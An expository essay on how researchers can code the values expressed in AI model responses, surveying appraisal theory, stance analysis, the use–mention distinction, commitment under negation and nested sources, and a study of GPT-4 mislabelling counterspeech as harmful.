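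Invoked attitude is difficult to identify because it depends on the reader's own values. If an assistant writes, "The new oven would do the work of two bakers," a reader who cares most about efficiency may take this as a recommendation, while one who cares most about jobs may take it as a warning. A coder who labels the sentence as favouring efficiency might be recording their own values instead of the assistant's.

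A study that counts only inscribed attitude will miss much of the attitude that advice invokes. An assistant that lists every expense of modernising the bakery and none of the benefits has steered the user, even if each statement is neutral. Recommendations often invoke attitude too. "I would get a lawyer to read the lease" contains no word for a good or bad quality, but it implies that caution is worth paying for.

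Fuoli finds no simple rule for separating explicit from indirect evaluation. The difference is better described as a matter of degree, but coders still have to choose a label. *Redefining attitude for studying explicit and indirect evaluations of human behaviour* (2022) tries to make the choice more systematic by identifying general linguistic triggers for each kind. It applies them to texts about ADHD, including a psychiatric manual and informal online exchanges. The scheme covers only evaluations of behaviour, so coders would need other triggers for evaluations of things such as loans and leases.

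Coders can disagree about invoked attitude. In Imamovic and colleagues' study, a trained linguist and one student chose appreciation for the sentence "We have knowledge", while another student saw no evaluation. A sentence can also contain both inscribed and invoked attitude. In the researchers' example, "Despite everything, she stood tall and smiled", "smiled" inscribes a positive feeling, and the whole sentence invokes a judgement that she is strong. The researchers think the disagreements arose partly because their instructions did not ask students to mark which evaluations were explicit. Value studies could avoid this problem by marking each evaluation as inscribed or invoked and reporting scores with and without the invoked ones. If the two scores differ greatly, the result depends heavily on the coders' inferences.

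### Attitude, sentiment and stance

Sentiment analysis, a more common way to label evaluation automatically, usually classifies a text as positive, negative or neutral in tone without identifying what the text evaluates. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points out that grief over civilian deaths is negative in sentiment but does not show which side the writer supports.

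To identify a writer's position, researchers use stance detection, which labels a text as for, against or neutral towards a particular target. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes this "evaluative alignment" from emotional tone. Attitude analysis also records targets, but it works on smaller pieces of text. In "The policy is harsh but necessary", a coder marks "harsh" as a negative evaluation and "necessary" as a positive one. To see that the positive one prevails, the coder also has to interpret "but", which belongs to the engagement system.

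*What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) tested whether these distinctions matter when a language model does the labelling. One dataset contained 2,390 tweets that people had labelled as supporting a politician, opposing them or expressing no opinion. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B each labelled the tweets three times, once for stance, once for emotional valence (whether the feeling is positive or negative) and once for sentiment, which the prompt did not define.

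For all three models, the stance prompt matched the human labels best, followed by the sentiment prompt and then the valence prompt. The stance prompt's lead was large for the two larger models. The models' sentiment labels agreed mostly with their valence labels, so the models largely treated "sentiment" as emotional tone. Burnham estimates that a researcher who used the sentiment prompt to measure opinions would get the right label at most about two-thirds of the time. On another 2,000 tweets, which people had labelled for valence, the valence prompt did slightly better than the sentiment prompt.

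These models are now well out of date, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gaps. But even a model that identified tone perfectly would label "harsh but necessary" as negative, and a researcher would be wrong to read that label as opposition to the policy. More recent stance research gives the model definitions of the labels. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) instructs the model to count a text as neutral if it "merely reports information", which keeps a factual report from counting as support. The same label covers texts that are unrelated to the target or too ambiguous to classify. A value study would do better to label these cases separately, because explaining a tradition is different from expressing mixed views about it.

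An attitude label does not show who holds the evaluation. Su and Hunston contrast "I get very bored with reading how difficult he is", in which the speaker evaluates something, with a sentence about an old Frenchman who was "delighted" with some tobacco and soap. The second sentence reports the Frenchman's evaluation, which its writer may not share. The students in Imamovic and colleagues' study were told to code only the speaker's emotions, but when a speaker mentioned people who "didn't really like the music", one student still labelled the sentence as affect. Coders could easily make the same mistake with an assistant's advice. "The loan is reckless" and "Your accountant thinks the loan is reckless" apply the same negative word to the same target, so a coder who records only the wording and the target will give them identical labels.

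## Telling what the writer endorses

Appraisal theory explains the difference between "The loan is reckless" and "Your accountant thinks the loan is reckless" through its engagement system, which describes how a writer adopts, entertains, reports or rejects a position. In *The Language of Evaluation*, Martin and White follow the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin in holding that people always speak against a background of other people's opinions. They classify wording by how much room it leaves for those opinions. A writer who makes a bare assertion, such as "The loan is reckless", does not acknowledge that anyone might disagree. With other wording, the writer acknowledges other views and either closes them down (contraction) or leaves them open (expansion).

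### One value claim in nine forms

Suppose the claim is that the bakery's traditions are worth keeping. An assistant could put it in any of these forms.

| Form | Example | What the writer commits to |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare assertion** | "The bakery's traditions are worth keeping." | the claim, with no sign that others might disagree |
| **Contraction: deny** | "The bakery's traditions are not worth keeping." | rejecting the claim |
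| **Contraction: counter** | "The bakery's traditions cost money, but they are worth keeping." | the claim, against the expectation that the cost would settle the matter |
| **Contraction: concur** | "Of course the bakery's traditions are worth keeping." | the claim, on the assumption that the reader agrees |
| **Contraction: pronounce** | "The fact is that the bakery's traditions are worth keeping." | the claim, with emphasis, against someone who doubts it |
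| **Contraction: endorse in the appraisal sense** | "The consultant's report shows that the bakery's traditions are worth keeping." | the claim, sharing responsibility for it with the report |
| **Expansion: entertain** | "Perhaps the bakery's traditions are worth keeping." | the claim as one possible view |
| **Expansion: acknowledge** | "Your father says that the bakery's traditions are worth keeping." | only that the father says so |
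| **Expansion: distance** | "Your father claims that the bakery's traditions are worth keeping." | only that the father says so, while openly declining responsibility for the claim |

Contraction is different from endorsement, because a denial closes down a view as firmly as "of course" does but counts against the value. Coders also need to record what the writer denies. "Keeping the traditions is not sentimental" contains a negative but defends tradition, because it rejects a criticism of it. Martin and White point out that a denial brings the rejected view into the text. They quote a British Heart Foundation advertisement that responds to readers who think there is something wrong with meat, bread and potatoes by saying there is not.

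Writers often concede a point before they counter it. In "Admittedly, the traditions give the shop its charm, but it has to make money", the assistant evaluates the traditions favourably but gives priority to making money. To represent this accurately, a coder has to record both values and which one takes priority. The wording can also show how willingly the writer concedes. Martin and White read "admittedly" as more reluctant than "certainly".

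In appraisal theory, "endorse" means vouching for an outside source, with verbs such as "show", "prove" and "demonstrate". This is much narrower than endorsement in the sense of committing to an evaluation in one's own voice. A writer who says "I love these traditions" endorses tradition, but not in the appraisal sense, because the sentence cites nobody. A writer who says "Surveys show that hand-baked bread sells for more" vouches for a source but doesn't endorse a value, since the claim is about prices. Someone who measured endorsement by counting the appraisal category would therefore miss most endorsements and include many plain facts.

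The system also treats the source of a claim as secondary. A report of someone else's words can fall under acknowledge, distance or endorse in the appraisal sense, depending on the verb. Martin and White chose this arrangement to describe how a text anticipates its readers' reactions, though they agree that analysts almost always need to establish the source as well. The source matters more for value coding, so it needs its own column.

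The reporting verb is only a clue to what the writer endorses. Martin and White leave open whether "claim" always distances the writer from the reported view, and they apply the label "acknowledge" only to the reporting verb, since the writer may take sides elsewhere. In "Your father rightly says that the traditions are worth keeping", the verb "says" is neutral, but "rightly" commits the assistant to the father's view. The categories are also open to revision. *Re-thinking Engagement* (Smith and Adendorff, 2014) illustrates a reworked version of the system with 40 letters to two South African newspapers.

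### The stance triangle

Engagement describes how a writer treats other views in general, but an assistant usually replies to one person, who may have just expressed a value. Du Bois's stance triangle fits this situation because its corners are two people and the object they both evaluate. In *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007), Du Bois sums up what each person does as "I evaluate something, and thereby position myself, and thereby align with you."

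In one of Du Bois's recorded conversations, Sam says, "I don't like those", and Angela answers, "I don't either." Angela evaluates the same things as Sam, positions herself as someone who dislikes them, and uses "either" to mark that her view matches his. Du Bois treats this alignment as a matter of degree. In another conversation, Ken says he would "love to go" to Nicaragua, and Joanne eventually says that she wants to go too. "Too" marks agreement, but "want" is weaker than "love", so she doesn't quite match his enthusiasm.

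Du Bois says that to interpret a stance, we need to know who is taking it, what it is about and which earlier stance it responds to. For example, a speaker called Melissa says "I totally agree" in response to something her mother said 29 lines earlier, and nobody could tell from her words alone what she agrees with. Likewise, nobody can tell what an assistant is endorsing when it says "Absolutely" without seeing the user's message, so coders who see only the assistant's side of a conversation will miss endorsements of this kind or have to guess at them.

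The triangle also helps coders separate support for a value from alignment with a person. Suppose the heir to the bakery writes, "I'd rather lose money than give up my family's traditions." Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | Position on tradition | Alignment with the user |
|---|---|---|
| "So would I. Traditions like that are worth more than money." | endorses it | agrees about the value and its priority |
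| "I can see how much this matters to you." | none | shows understanding without sharing the evaluation |
| "I'd hate to lose those traditions too, but I'd put your staff's wages first." | endorses it, with lower priority | agrees in part |
| "Then keep baking by hand. Customers pay extra for it." | none | agrees about what to do, for a commercial reason |

A coder who asks only whether the assistant supports the user might label all four replies as supporting tradition. Recording the object of each evaluation prevents this mistake. The object in the second reply is the user's feeling, and the object in the last is a way of baking that brings in money.

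Du Bois treats alignment and evaluation as aspects of a single act, and he notes that "I agree with you" also implies endorsing what the other person said. A coder can separate the two only when the assistant responds to something other than the value, such as the user's distress or right to decide. Martin and White describe this possibility more directly, arguing that a speaker can build solidarity with people who disagree by treating their view as legitimate. An assistant that writes "Plenty of sensible owners would choose as you have" may be doing this, so a coder should hesitate before calling the sentence an endorsement.

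Du Bois's distinction between a stance lead, which comes first, and a stance follow, which responds to it, could be useful for scoring. An assistant that praises tradition to a traditionalist and innovation to a moderniser will be scored as endorsing both values. If nearly all of these endorsements are follows, the score mostly reflects what the assistant's users value. Leads are better evidence of the assistant's own tendencies, although the topic of the conversation can prompt them too.

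### Grammatical markers and Hyland's model

Du Bois offers a way to interpret an exchange but no list of words to look for. Biber and Finegan come closer to one with their grammatical markers of stance, such as "unfortunately", "probably" and "I hope that". Bhattacharya and colleagues note that Biber's later work with other linguists treats judgements of a claim's certainty, reliability and limitations as part of stance. Software can find markers like these fairly easily, which makes them attractive for studying large collections of text.

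Searching for grammatical markers also misses many evaluations. "This place is beautiful" has no such marker, because the adjective alone expresses the evaluation. *Emerging Trends in the Register of Persuasion Considering Appraisal in English* (Zanfei, 2024) applies appraisal theory to persuasive texts by Claude 3 Opus. It explains that Biber and Susan Conrad infer a stance from the value-laden word in such cases, but distinguish this from a grammatical construction that expresses a stance towards a whole clause. It also cites work by Biber and Jesse Egbert, which found that online texts that mix genres persuade much more through evaluative words than through grammatical stance. A tool that searched an assistant's advice only for grammatical markers could therefore miss most of its persuasive wording.

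Ken Hyland, who studies academic writing, groups hedges ("perhaps"), boosters ("clearly"), attitude markers ("surprisingly") and references to oneself under stance. He uses "engagement" for the ways a writer addresses readers, such as questions, instructions and the word "you". In appraisal theory, however, "perhaps" is a typical example of engagement. Two studies of "engagement" may therefore have counted almost entirely different words.

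| Approach | Question it answers for a value coder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Engagement in appraisal theory** | How does the writer treat a claim and its alternatives? | which value the claim conveys |
| **Du Bois's triangle** | What is the writer evaluating, and how does this relate to the other person's view? | which wording to search for |
| **Biber and Finegan's markers** | Where does the grammar mark a feeling about a claim or certainty of it? | evaluations that only a word's meaning conveys |
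| **Hyland's markers** | How does the writer show confidence and attitude, and address readers? | whether confident wording makes room for other views |

The approaches disagree most clearly about confident language. Hyland would group "I'm convinced that the traditions are worth keeping" with "I contend that the traditions are worth keeping", because both strengthen the claim. Martin and White put "I'm convinced" in the same category as "perhaps", because they see it as presenting the claim as one person's conclusion, which leaves room for other conclusions. They put "I contend" in a different category because they see it as challenging an opponent.

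Hyland's grouping is more useful for measuring endorsement. Both speakers commit to the value, and a score that gave "I'm convinced" the same weight as "perhaps" would be misleading. Appraisal theory can make this distinction through graduation, since Martin and White also rank "I suspect", "I believe" and "I am convinced" from weak to strong. A coder who uses the engagement categories needs to record this strength as well.

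### Values that look like facts

A bare assertion counts as an endorsement only if it contains an evaluation, so analysts have to read the engagement label together with the attitude label. "The bakery opened in 1962" is a bare assertion that expresses no value. "The banks have been greedy" has the same grammatical form but condemns the banks. Martin and White therefore reject the traditional description of bare assertions as objective, though they are easy to mistake for neutral reporting because they contain no "I think" or "in my view".

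Sometimes a writer hedges one value while asserting another flatly. Martin and White discuss an Australian radio interviewer who asked the prime minister about bank fees. The interviewer said that "there is an argument" that the banks had been "a bit greedy", but added "good on them, they're entitled" to their high profits. The cautious wording draws attention to the criticism. The approval of profit is presented as something no listener would question, though the interviewer commits to it more firmly. A coder who looked for explicit markers of opinion would find the criticism and could easily miss the approval.

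Writers can hide a value even further by taking it for granted. Martin and White quote a speech in the Canadian parliament that began "After nine years of the government's betrayal of the promised progressive agenda". The speaker treats the betrayal as known instead of asserting it. An assistant does the same if it asks, "How will you make up for years of neglecting the bakery's traditions?" Coders can bring out the hidden claim by turning the phrase into a sentence, "You have neglected the bakery's traditions", and coding that. The verb "neglect" implies that the traditions deserved care.

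### "I think" as a hedge or a commitment

When an assistant writes "I think the lease runs until March," the words "I think" signal that it may have the date wrong. In "I think you owe your staff an honest answer," they sound more like a considered opinion, and the assistant clearly supports honesty. Martin and White report that the linguists Karin Aijmer and Anne-Marie Simon-Vandenbergen found that "I think" tends to be tentative with factual claims and to express authority with opinions.

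Martin and White hesitate to divide facts from opinions so sharply, but they agree that the phrase's meaning depends on its context. Põldvere, Fuoli and Paradis (2016) used recorded speech and an experiment to investigate whether people use "I think", "I know", "I doubt" and similar phrases to invite other views or to fend them off. A coder can't use a word list to decide in advance which of the two a phrase is doing.

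A hedge can also apply to only part of a claim. Martin and White quote a newspaper that called a speech "probably the most immature, irresponsible, disgraceful and misleading" that a British prime minister had ever given. "Probably" leaves room for readers who think another speech was worse, but hardly for those who liked this one. Replacing it with "possibly" would barely soften the attack. Similarly, if an assistant writes that honesty is "probably the most important thing you can offer your staff", it is hedging only the ranking. It still treats honesty as important, so a coder should record an endorsement.

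Recommendations cause a related problem. Martin and White classify "You should keep the traditions" under entertain, because "should" presents the obligation as the speaker's own assessment. They treat a command such as "Keep the traditions" like a bare assertion, because it allows no other action. A coder can't tell from either label how strongly the assistant supports tradition, or whether tradition is the reason for the advice. The force of a verb such as "must" may also depend on the variety of English. Zanfei cites research on parliamentary debates from 1901 to 2015, which found that "must" declined in Britain and Australia while weaker verbs of obligation became more common. The pattern did not appear in South Africa. Coders from different countries may therefore disagree about how much pressure "must" conveys.

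### Balanced answers that lean

Assistants often respond to a disputed question by setting out both sides. Takanashi, in *Stance*, a handbook entry, reports the view that even a neutral stance is a form of stancetaking. Neutrality can itself express a value such as fairness, but the harder task for a coder is to decide whether an apparently neutral answer favours one side. Suppose an assistant writes:

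> Some people say that baking by hand gives a shop its character. Industry surveys have found that modern ovens cut energy bills, reduce injuries and free bakers to try new products. The choice is yours.

The answer doesn't openly recommend either option, but it leans towards modernising. The assistant merely acknowledges the case for tradition, with "some people say", and endorses the case for modern ovens in the appraisal sense, with "have found". It also attributes the two cases to different sources. Martin and White observe that writers can make a reported view more credible by citing someone of high status or many people, and less credible by showing that few people hold it. White (2009) similarly observes that the impersonal style of news reports can make the author's role less noticeable without removing it.

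Swapping the reporting verbs is a good way to test which view the writer endorses. Martin and White do this with a newspaper report in which an Australian government minister "said" that an inquiry was a waste of money, while a group of Aboriginal women "claim" that their opposition to a bridge rests on religious beliefs. The reporter distances the paper from the women but not from the minister. When Martin and White exchange the two verbs, the report distances the paper from the minister instead. A coder can do the same with the bakery answer. If surveys "have found" that customers love hand-made bread and "some people say" that modern ovens save money, the answer favours tradition again.

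The test cannot detect favour shown only through order or amount of detail, because engagement has no category for either. The bakery answer, for example, gives one reason for tradition and three for modernising, and it puts the case for modernising second, where no counterargument follows. But an imbalance is not always a sign of favour, because a fair summary of one-sided evidence will also be one-sided. Coders would therefore do better to label such an answer as leaning than as endorsing. Researchers could then collect many answers to the same question and check whether one side regularly gets stronger verbs, better sources and longer treatment.

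### Labelling engagement automatically

Eguchi and Kyle (2023), in *Span Identification of Epistemic Stance-Taking in Academic Written English*, trained software to find and classify engagement wording after annotators had marked it by hand in 4,688 sentences of academic English. The best model averaged an F1 score of 0.72 across the categories. F1 combines the share of the software's labels that are correct with the share of the human labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The annotators scored 0.66 against one another before they settled their disagreements.

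The result shows that a fairly small language model can learn the categories about as well as trained people apply them independently. It doesn't show that the software is better than the annotators at recognising engagement, because it was trained and tested on labels that people had already discussed and corrected, which are more consistent than first attempts. Academic prose also makes the task easier in one respect, because its writers cite sources in conventional ways. An assistant's advice contains more recommendations, reassurance and direct replies, so a researcher would have to test the software again on that kind of text.

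The choice of categories also limits how useful automatic labels are for scoring values. *Engagement coding scheme*, a manual for annotators, merges acknowledge and distance into one category called attribute. Software trained on such labels could not distinguish "your father says" from "your father claims", but this matters little for endorsement, because the assistant doesn't commit to the father's view in either case. The entertain category is a bigger problem because it covers both "may" and "I believe", so the label could mean that the assistant is raising a possibility or defending a conviction.

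Kiesling, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Interactional Stancetaking in Online Forums*, also tried to label the relationship between speakers, annotating Reddit discussions for affect, investment (how strongly the writer commits to what they are saying) and alignment with the other person. Simple models based only on which words occurred predicted these labels with moderate accuracy. Separate scales suit value coding because an assistant can be warm towards a user, firmly committed to its advice and opposed to the user's view at once. The scales don't identify which value is at stake, so a coder would still have to label it.

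## Quoted, reported and hypothetical evaluations

Writers can present an evaluation without endorsing it. They can report it with a verb such as "say" or "claim", quote it, ask about it, suppose it for the sake of argument or deny it. A coder has to distinguish all of these from endorsement.

### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bread is cheap" uses the word "bread" to talk about food, while "'Bread' has five letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Wilson (2012) noted in *The Creation of a Corpus of English Metalanguage* that explicit definitions of this distinction were hard to find, and supplied one. Under this definition, writers mention words when they produce them to draw attention to a property of the words themselves, such as their spelling, meaning or original source.

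Annotators could not apply the definition consistently because it was too abstract, so Wilson replaced it with a substitution test. The annotator replaces the words with "that word", "that phrase" or "that sentence" and checks whether the meaning stays the same. Here is the test applied to four sentences about the family bakery.

| Original | After substitution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Tradition" comes from Latin. | That word comes from Latin. | same meaning, so mention |
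| Tradition is worth keeping. | That word is worth keeping. | different meaning, so use |
| Your father said, "Tradition is worth keeping." | Your father said that sentence. | same meaning, so mention |
| Your father said that tradition is worth keeping. | Your father said that that word is worth keeping. | different meaning, so use |

The test gives different results for the last two sentences, although both report the father's opinion and neither commits the assistant to it. It classifies the words correctly, because in an indirect report the assistant uses the word "tradition" to talk about tradition. But a value coder needs to know whether the assistant shares the evaluation. Coding values therefore requires a broader definition of mention than Wilson's, one that includes presenting either words or an evaluation as something to discuss without thereby committing to it.

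Quotation marks do not reliably identify even the narrower kind of mention. Wilson collected 2,393 phrases from Wikipedia that were in quotation marks, italics or bold and stood near a word such as "term" or "call". Only 629, about a quarter, were mentioned language. Writers also use these markings for other purposes, such as titles and emphasis, and often omit them in informal text.

People can recognise mentioned words fairly reliably when someone has already picked out the phrase. Wilson and three other annotators labelled 100 of the phrases. The average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.74 for whether a phrase was mentioned, and 0.61 when they also labelled the type of mention.

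### The Frege–Geach point

Conditionals show most clearly why a coder can't judge an evaluative clause on its own. In the 1960s the philosopher Peter Geach set out an argument that he credited to the logician Gottlob Frege. A simplified version of his example is:

> If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
>
> Lying is wrong.
>
> Therefore, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

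Only the second line condemns lying. The first contains the words "lying is wrong", but someone who thinks lying is harmless could accept the line as a whole.

Geach was arguing against expressivism, the view that calling something wrong expresses disapproval instead of stating a fact. If "lying is wrong" expresses disapproval in the second line but not in the first, its meaning seems to change halfway through. The argument would then be invalid, yet it is plainly valid. In one of several expressivist replies, Simon Blackburn proposed that the first line also expresses disapproval, but of holding one moral attitude without another. A coder doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the first line alone does not condemn lying.

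The same three words occur in a line that condemns lying and in a line that doesn't, so the difference must come from the surrounding text. Coders therefore have to judge commitment from the whole construction that contains the evaluation.

If an assistant writes the conditional "If tradition matters to you, keep the wood-fired oven," it commits to the view that keeping the oven is a good way to honour tradition, but leaves open whether tradition matters. Such conditionals are useful because they let assistants advise people whose values differ. A coder who counted each one as an endorsement of the value it mentions would attribute to the assistant whatever values its users might hold.

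Ignoring every sentence with "if" would also cause mistakes. "If you cared about your staff, you would have told them about the sale" criticises the user and treats care for staff as a standard. Some questions also express evaluations. "Isn't honesty worth more than a quick sale?" endorses honesty, while "Is the tradition worth the cost?" leaves the matter open.

### Commitment under negation and questions

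Linguists say that a clause projects when readers take the speaker to be committed to it even though it falls under a negation or a question, which would normally cancel the commitment (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, *The CommitmentBank*, 2019). Whether a clause projects often depends on the verb. In *Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2019) point out that someone who asks the title question believes that Florence is packed. Replacing "know" with "think" removes that commitment.

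An assistant's advice can work the same way.

| Sentence | What the assistant commits to |
|---|---|
| "Does your sister know that the loan is reckless?" | the loan is reckless |
| "Does your sister think that the loan is reckless?" | nothing about the loan |
| "Your father won't admit that the loan is reckless." | the loan is reckless |
| "Your father won't say that the loan is reckless." | nothing about the loan |
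| "I don't think that the loan is reckless." | the loan is not reckless |

Taken literally, the last sentence only denies that the assistant has a certain thought. Readers nevertheless take it as a verdict on the loan.

The CommitmentBank is a collection of 1,200 passages from newspapers, fiction and conversation. Each passage contains a clause embedded under a negation, a question, a conditional or a word such as "might". At least eight native speakers of English rated how certain the speaker was that the clause was true, from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true). In one passage, a speaker says they don't believe that people should be allowed to carry guns in their vehicles. The average rating was −2.64, so the raters took the speaker to oppose allowing this. Jiang and de Marneffe tested a rule-based program from 2017 on the same passage, and it gave a rating of +3. A value coder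 who made that mistake would record the speaker as a supporter of gun rights.

People often disagreed about the harder passages. Krippendorff's alpha for the full collection was 0.53, too low for even tentative conclusions by the usual standard in social science. Jiang and de Marneffe also selected 556 passages on which at least 80% of the ratings fell into the same range (committed to the clause, committed to its opposite, or uncommitted). In only 37 of these did people agree that the speaker was uncommitted. This is partly because "uncommitted" was the single rating 0, while each other range covered three ratings. These cases matter most for recognising mention, but they were also the hardest for the software. The rule-based program identified none of them, and a neural network reached an F1 score of only 0.11.

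Both programs are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. The human disagreement is more informative. The collection contains only constructions that make commitment hard to judge, so coders would probably agree more often about ordinary advice. But if they could choose only "endorses" or "does not endorse", they would have to pick one even in cases where readers differ. A graded scale or an "unclear" label would show how many such cases there are.

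### Nested sources

Reports can also contain other reports. If an assistant writes, "Your sister says that your father thinks the loan is reckless," it attributes the judgment "reckless" to the father and the report of that judgment to the sister. Computational linguists developed ways to record this nesting long before researchers coded the values of language models.

Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie (2005), in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language*, described the annotation scheme behind the MPQA opinion corpus and tested it on 10,000 sentences from the world's press. (This is Theresa Wilson, not the author of the substitution test.) In the MPQA annotation guide, the source of an opinion is a list that starts with the writer, because readers know of other people's opinions only through the writer. The list "w,smith,miller" means that the writer quotes Smith, who quotes Miller.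 In the loan example, the list would be the assistant, the sister and the father. The annotator would mark "reckless" as negative according to that whole list, so the label doesn't make the criticism the assistant's own.

FactBank, a collection of 208 news documents, goes further by recording what each source commits to. Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008), in *From structure to interpretation*, explain it with this sentence about a Russian newspaper and the leaders of seven large economies:

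> Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy.

To code the example, an annotator first finds the words that introduce a new source ("said" and "pretended"), then identifies the source each word introduces, and finally decides what each source commits to.

| Source | Position on "everything was OK" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| the writer | uncommitted | the writer only reports what the newspaper said |
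| Izvestiya, according to the writer | false | "pretended" implies that everything was not OK |
| the G-7 leaders, according to Izvestiya, according to the writer | true | this is what they presented as the case |

FactBank records whether sources take something to be true rather than whether they think it is good, but the sentence still suits value coding because "OK" is an evaluation. A coder who gives the whole sentence one label discards two of the three positions. Only the first row is relevant to scoring the writer's own values.

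Saurí and Pustejovsky criticise MPQA for allowing only one relevant source for each event. This restriction matters less for measuring only the assistant's values, which requires a single position for each evaluation. It would matter for a study of how an assistant presents a disagreement between two people.

FactBank's annotators agreed well at every step. Kappa was 0.88 for finding the words that introduce a source, 0.95 for identifying the source and 0.82 for deciding what the source commits to. Saurí and Pustejovsky compare the last figure with an earlier project in which coders rated certainty on five levels. Kappa in that project was only 0.15, or 0.41 with stricter instructions. Dividing the work into steps may explain part of the higher agreement, although the two tasks were different. It may also have helped that software gave FactBank's annotators a list of candidates for each source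 and that news reports usually name their sources clearly.

Around two-thirds of the disagreements that Saurí and Pustejovsky examined came from ambiguous sentences. Often the annotators could not tell how much of a sentence belonged to the report. The same ambiguity arises in "Your father says that the reckless loan will sink the shop," where "reckless" might be the father's word or one the assistant added.

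### How often a model judge mistook mention for use

A language model that labels values could draw these distinctions in principle and still make mistakes. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested for such mistakes on counterspeech, replies that challenge hateful or misleading posts. These replies often repeat the claim they oppose. For example, one person posts that a vaccine is gene therapy, and another replies that calling it gene therapy is inaccurate.

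The researchers took 1,826 pairs of a harmful post and a reply. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its post averaged 3.4 words. They gave GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5 a definition of use and mention, and asked them whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. In a separate task, the models labelled each text as harmful or not. The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4's harmfulness labels by adding a definition of the distinction, an instruction that mentioning harmful language does not make a text harmful, and worked examples. They told the model to reason step by step and to decide between use and mention before labelling the text.

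| GPT-4's results | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions mistaken for use | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Uses mistaken for mention | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Counterspeech labelled harmful, ordinary prompt | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| Counterspeech labelled harmful, with the remedy | 1.6% | 4.2% |
| Harmful posts labelled harmful, ordinary prompt | 80.0% | 92.0% |
| Harmful posts labelled harmful, with the remedy | 77.6% | 89.6% |

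GPT-4 mostly erred by classifying mention as use. A judge with this bias would attribute values to an assistant that only discusses them. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite bias on misinformation, where it classified 8.1% of mentions as use but 49.8% of uses as mention. Two model judges can therefore bias the same value score in opposite directions, so researchers need to know each judge's errors before they can correct its scores.

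GPT-4 sometimes misread counterspeech as using words that the text only mentioned. It labelled 15.8% of those texts as harmful, compared with 4.5% of the counterspeech it had read correctly. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that the first mistake leads to the second. The figures fit that explanation, but they compare different texts, and a confusing text could cause both mistakes independently.

The remedy provides better evidence because GPT-4 labelled the same texts with and without it. False alarms fell by 7.3 percentage points for hate speech and 6.0 for misinformation. The share of harmful posts that GPT-4 missed rose by only about 2.4 percentage points in each case, which suggests that the instruction did not simply make it more lenient. The definition and instruction alone brought false alarms down to 5.4% and 7.3%, and examples alone brought them down to 5.0% and 5.3%. A value study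 could easily add a few examples of mention to its prompt.

Quotation marks did not stop GPT-4 from mislabelling counterspeech as harmful. For misinformation, it mislabelled 25.0% of the replies with quotation marks, compared with 9.8% of those without. The researchers suggest that people quote word for word when the original language is more severe. The 25.0% figure seems to come from only about 20 replies, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

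Gligorić and colleagues also report fewer errors when the reply contained strong words of disagreement, such as "lies" or "misleading". An assistant usually disagrees more politely, which could make its mentions harder to recognise. Some of GPT-4's errors also seem to come from the topic. It wrongly labelled 12.2% of the counterspeech about Jewish people as hate speech but only 1.2% of that about women, and words such as "vaccine" were linked to errors with misinformation. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model oversensitive to certain health terms. Such errors are less likely when the topic is tradition or thoroughness.

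GPT-4 is far behind current models, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test on models from 2025 or 2026, so the error rates are out of date. Researchers studying values could run their own version by writing pairs of passages in which an assistant endorses a value in one and only mentions it in the other, then checking whether their model judge can tell them apart. They should not rely on the judge's explanation of the distinction, because *Speaking of Language* (2026) argues that learning how people use words is different from being able to describe that use when prompted. A judge might therefore explain the distinction well but apply it badly, or the reverse.

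### When a mention still evaluates

Coders can't treat every mention as neutral either. The linguist Christopher Potts studied expressives, words such as "damn" and "bastard" that convey a feeling separately from the claim being made. The feeling tends to remain in constructions that would cancel an ordinary evaluation. "If the loan is reckless, don't sign" does not criticise the loan, but "If the damn oven breaks again, call a repairman" shows annoyance with the oven. "Your sister thinks that the damn oven is worth keeping" also shows annoyance, probably the speaker's, since the sister likes the oven.

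Potts at first held that the feeling an expressive conveys almost always belongs to the speaker. In 2009 Jesse Harris and Potts tested this with two experiments and a study of real texts. They found that an expressive can convey someone else's feeling, even without a verb such as "think" or "say" to introduce that person, but this is rare in practice. They concluded that context determines whose feeling it is. A coder can therefore start by attributing an expressive to the writer and change the label if the context points to someone else.

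These findings are about indirect reports. In direct quotation, an expressive normally conveys the attitude of the person quoted. Slurs are more difficult, because many people find them offensive even in quotation. Gligorić and colleagues note that people disagree about whether it is acceptable to mention certain slurs, especially when a milder form is available. But a historian who prints a slur in full may upset readers without sharing the view of the person who said it. If an assistant does the same, a coder might record that it put accuracy above sparing the reader's feelings, but should not record the quoted contempt as the assistant's own.

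Irony causes the opposite problem, because nothing in the wording, such as quotation marks or a reporting verb, marks it as mention. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that an ironic speaker echoes a thought to show what they think of it. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour may be echoing the forecast and mocking it, although the words are favourable.

Suppose an assistant writes, "You want to borrow three times what the bakery earns. Very prudent." The assistant is ironically criticising the loan as imprudent, and so endorses prudence. A coder who reads the remark literally will record praise for the loan. A coder who notices the irony might reverse too much and record the assistant as rejecting prudence.

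A writer can echo an evaluation to agree with it as well as to mock it. On a sunny day, for example, someone might repeat the forecaster's "lovely weather" in agreement. Coders therefore have to record separately whether the writer is mentioning an evaluation and what position the writer takes on it. Counterspeech also needs both labels because it mentions a claim in order to reject it, and the results would omit the rejection if a coder recorded only the mention. The MPQA guide includes an experimental label for sarcastic attitudes, which at least lets annotators mark sarcasm for checking.

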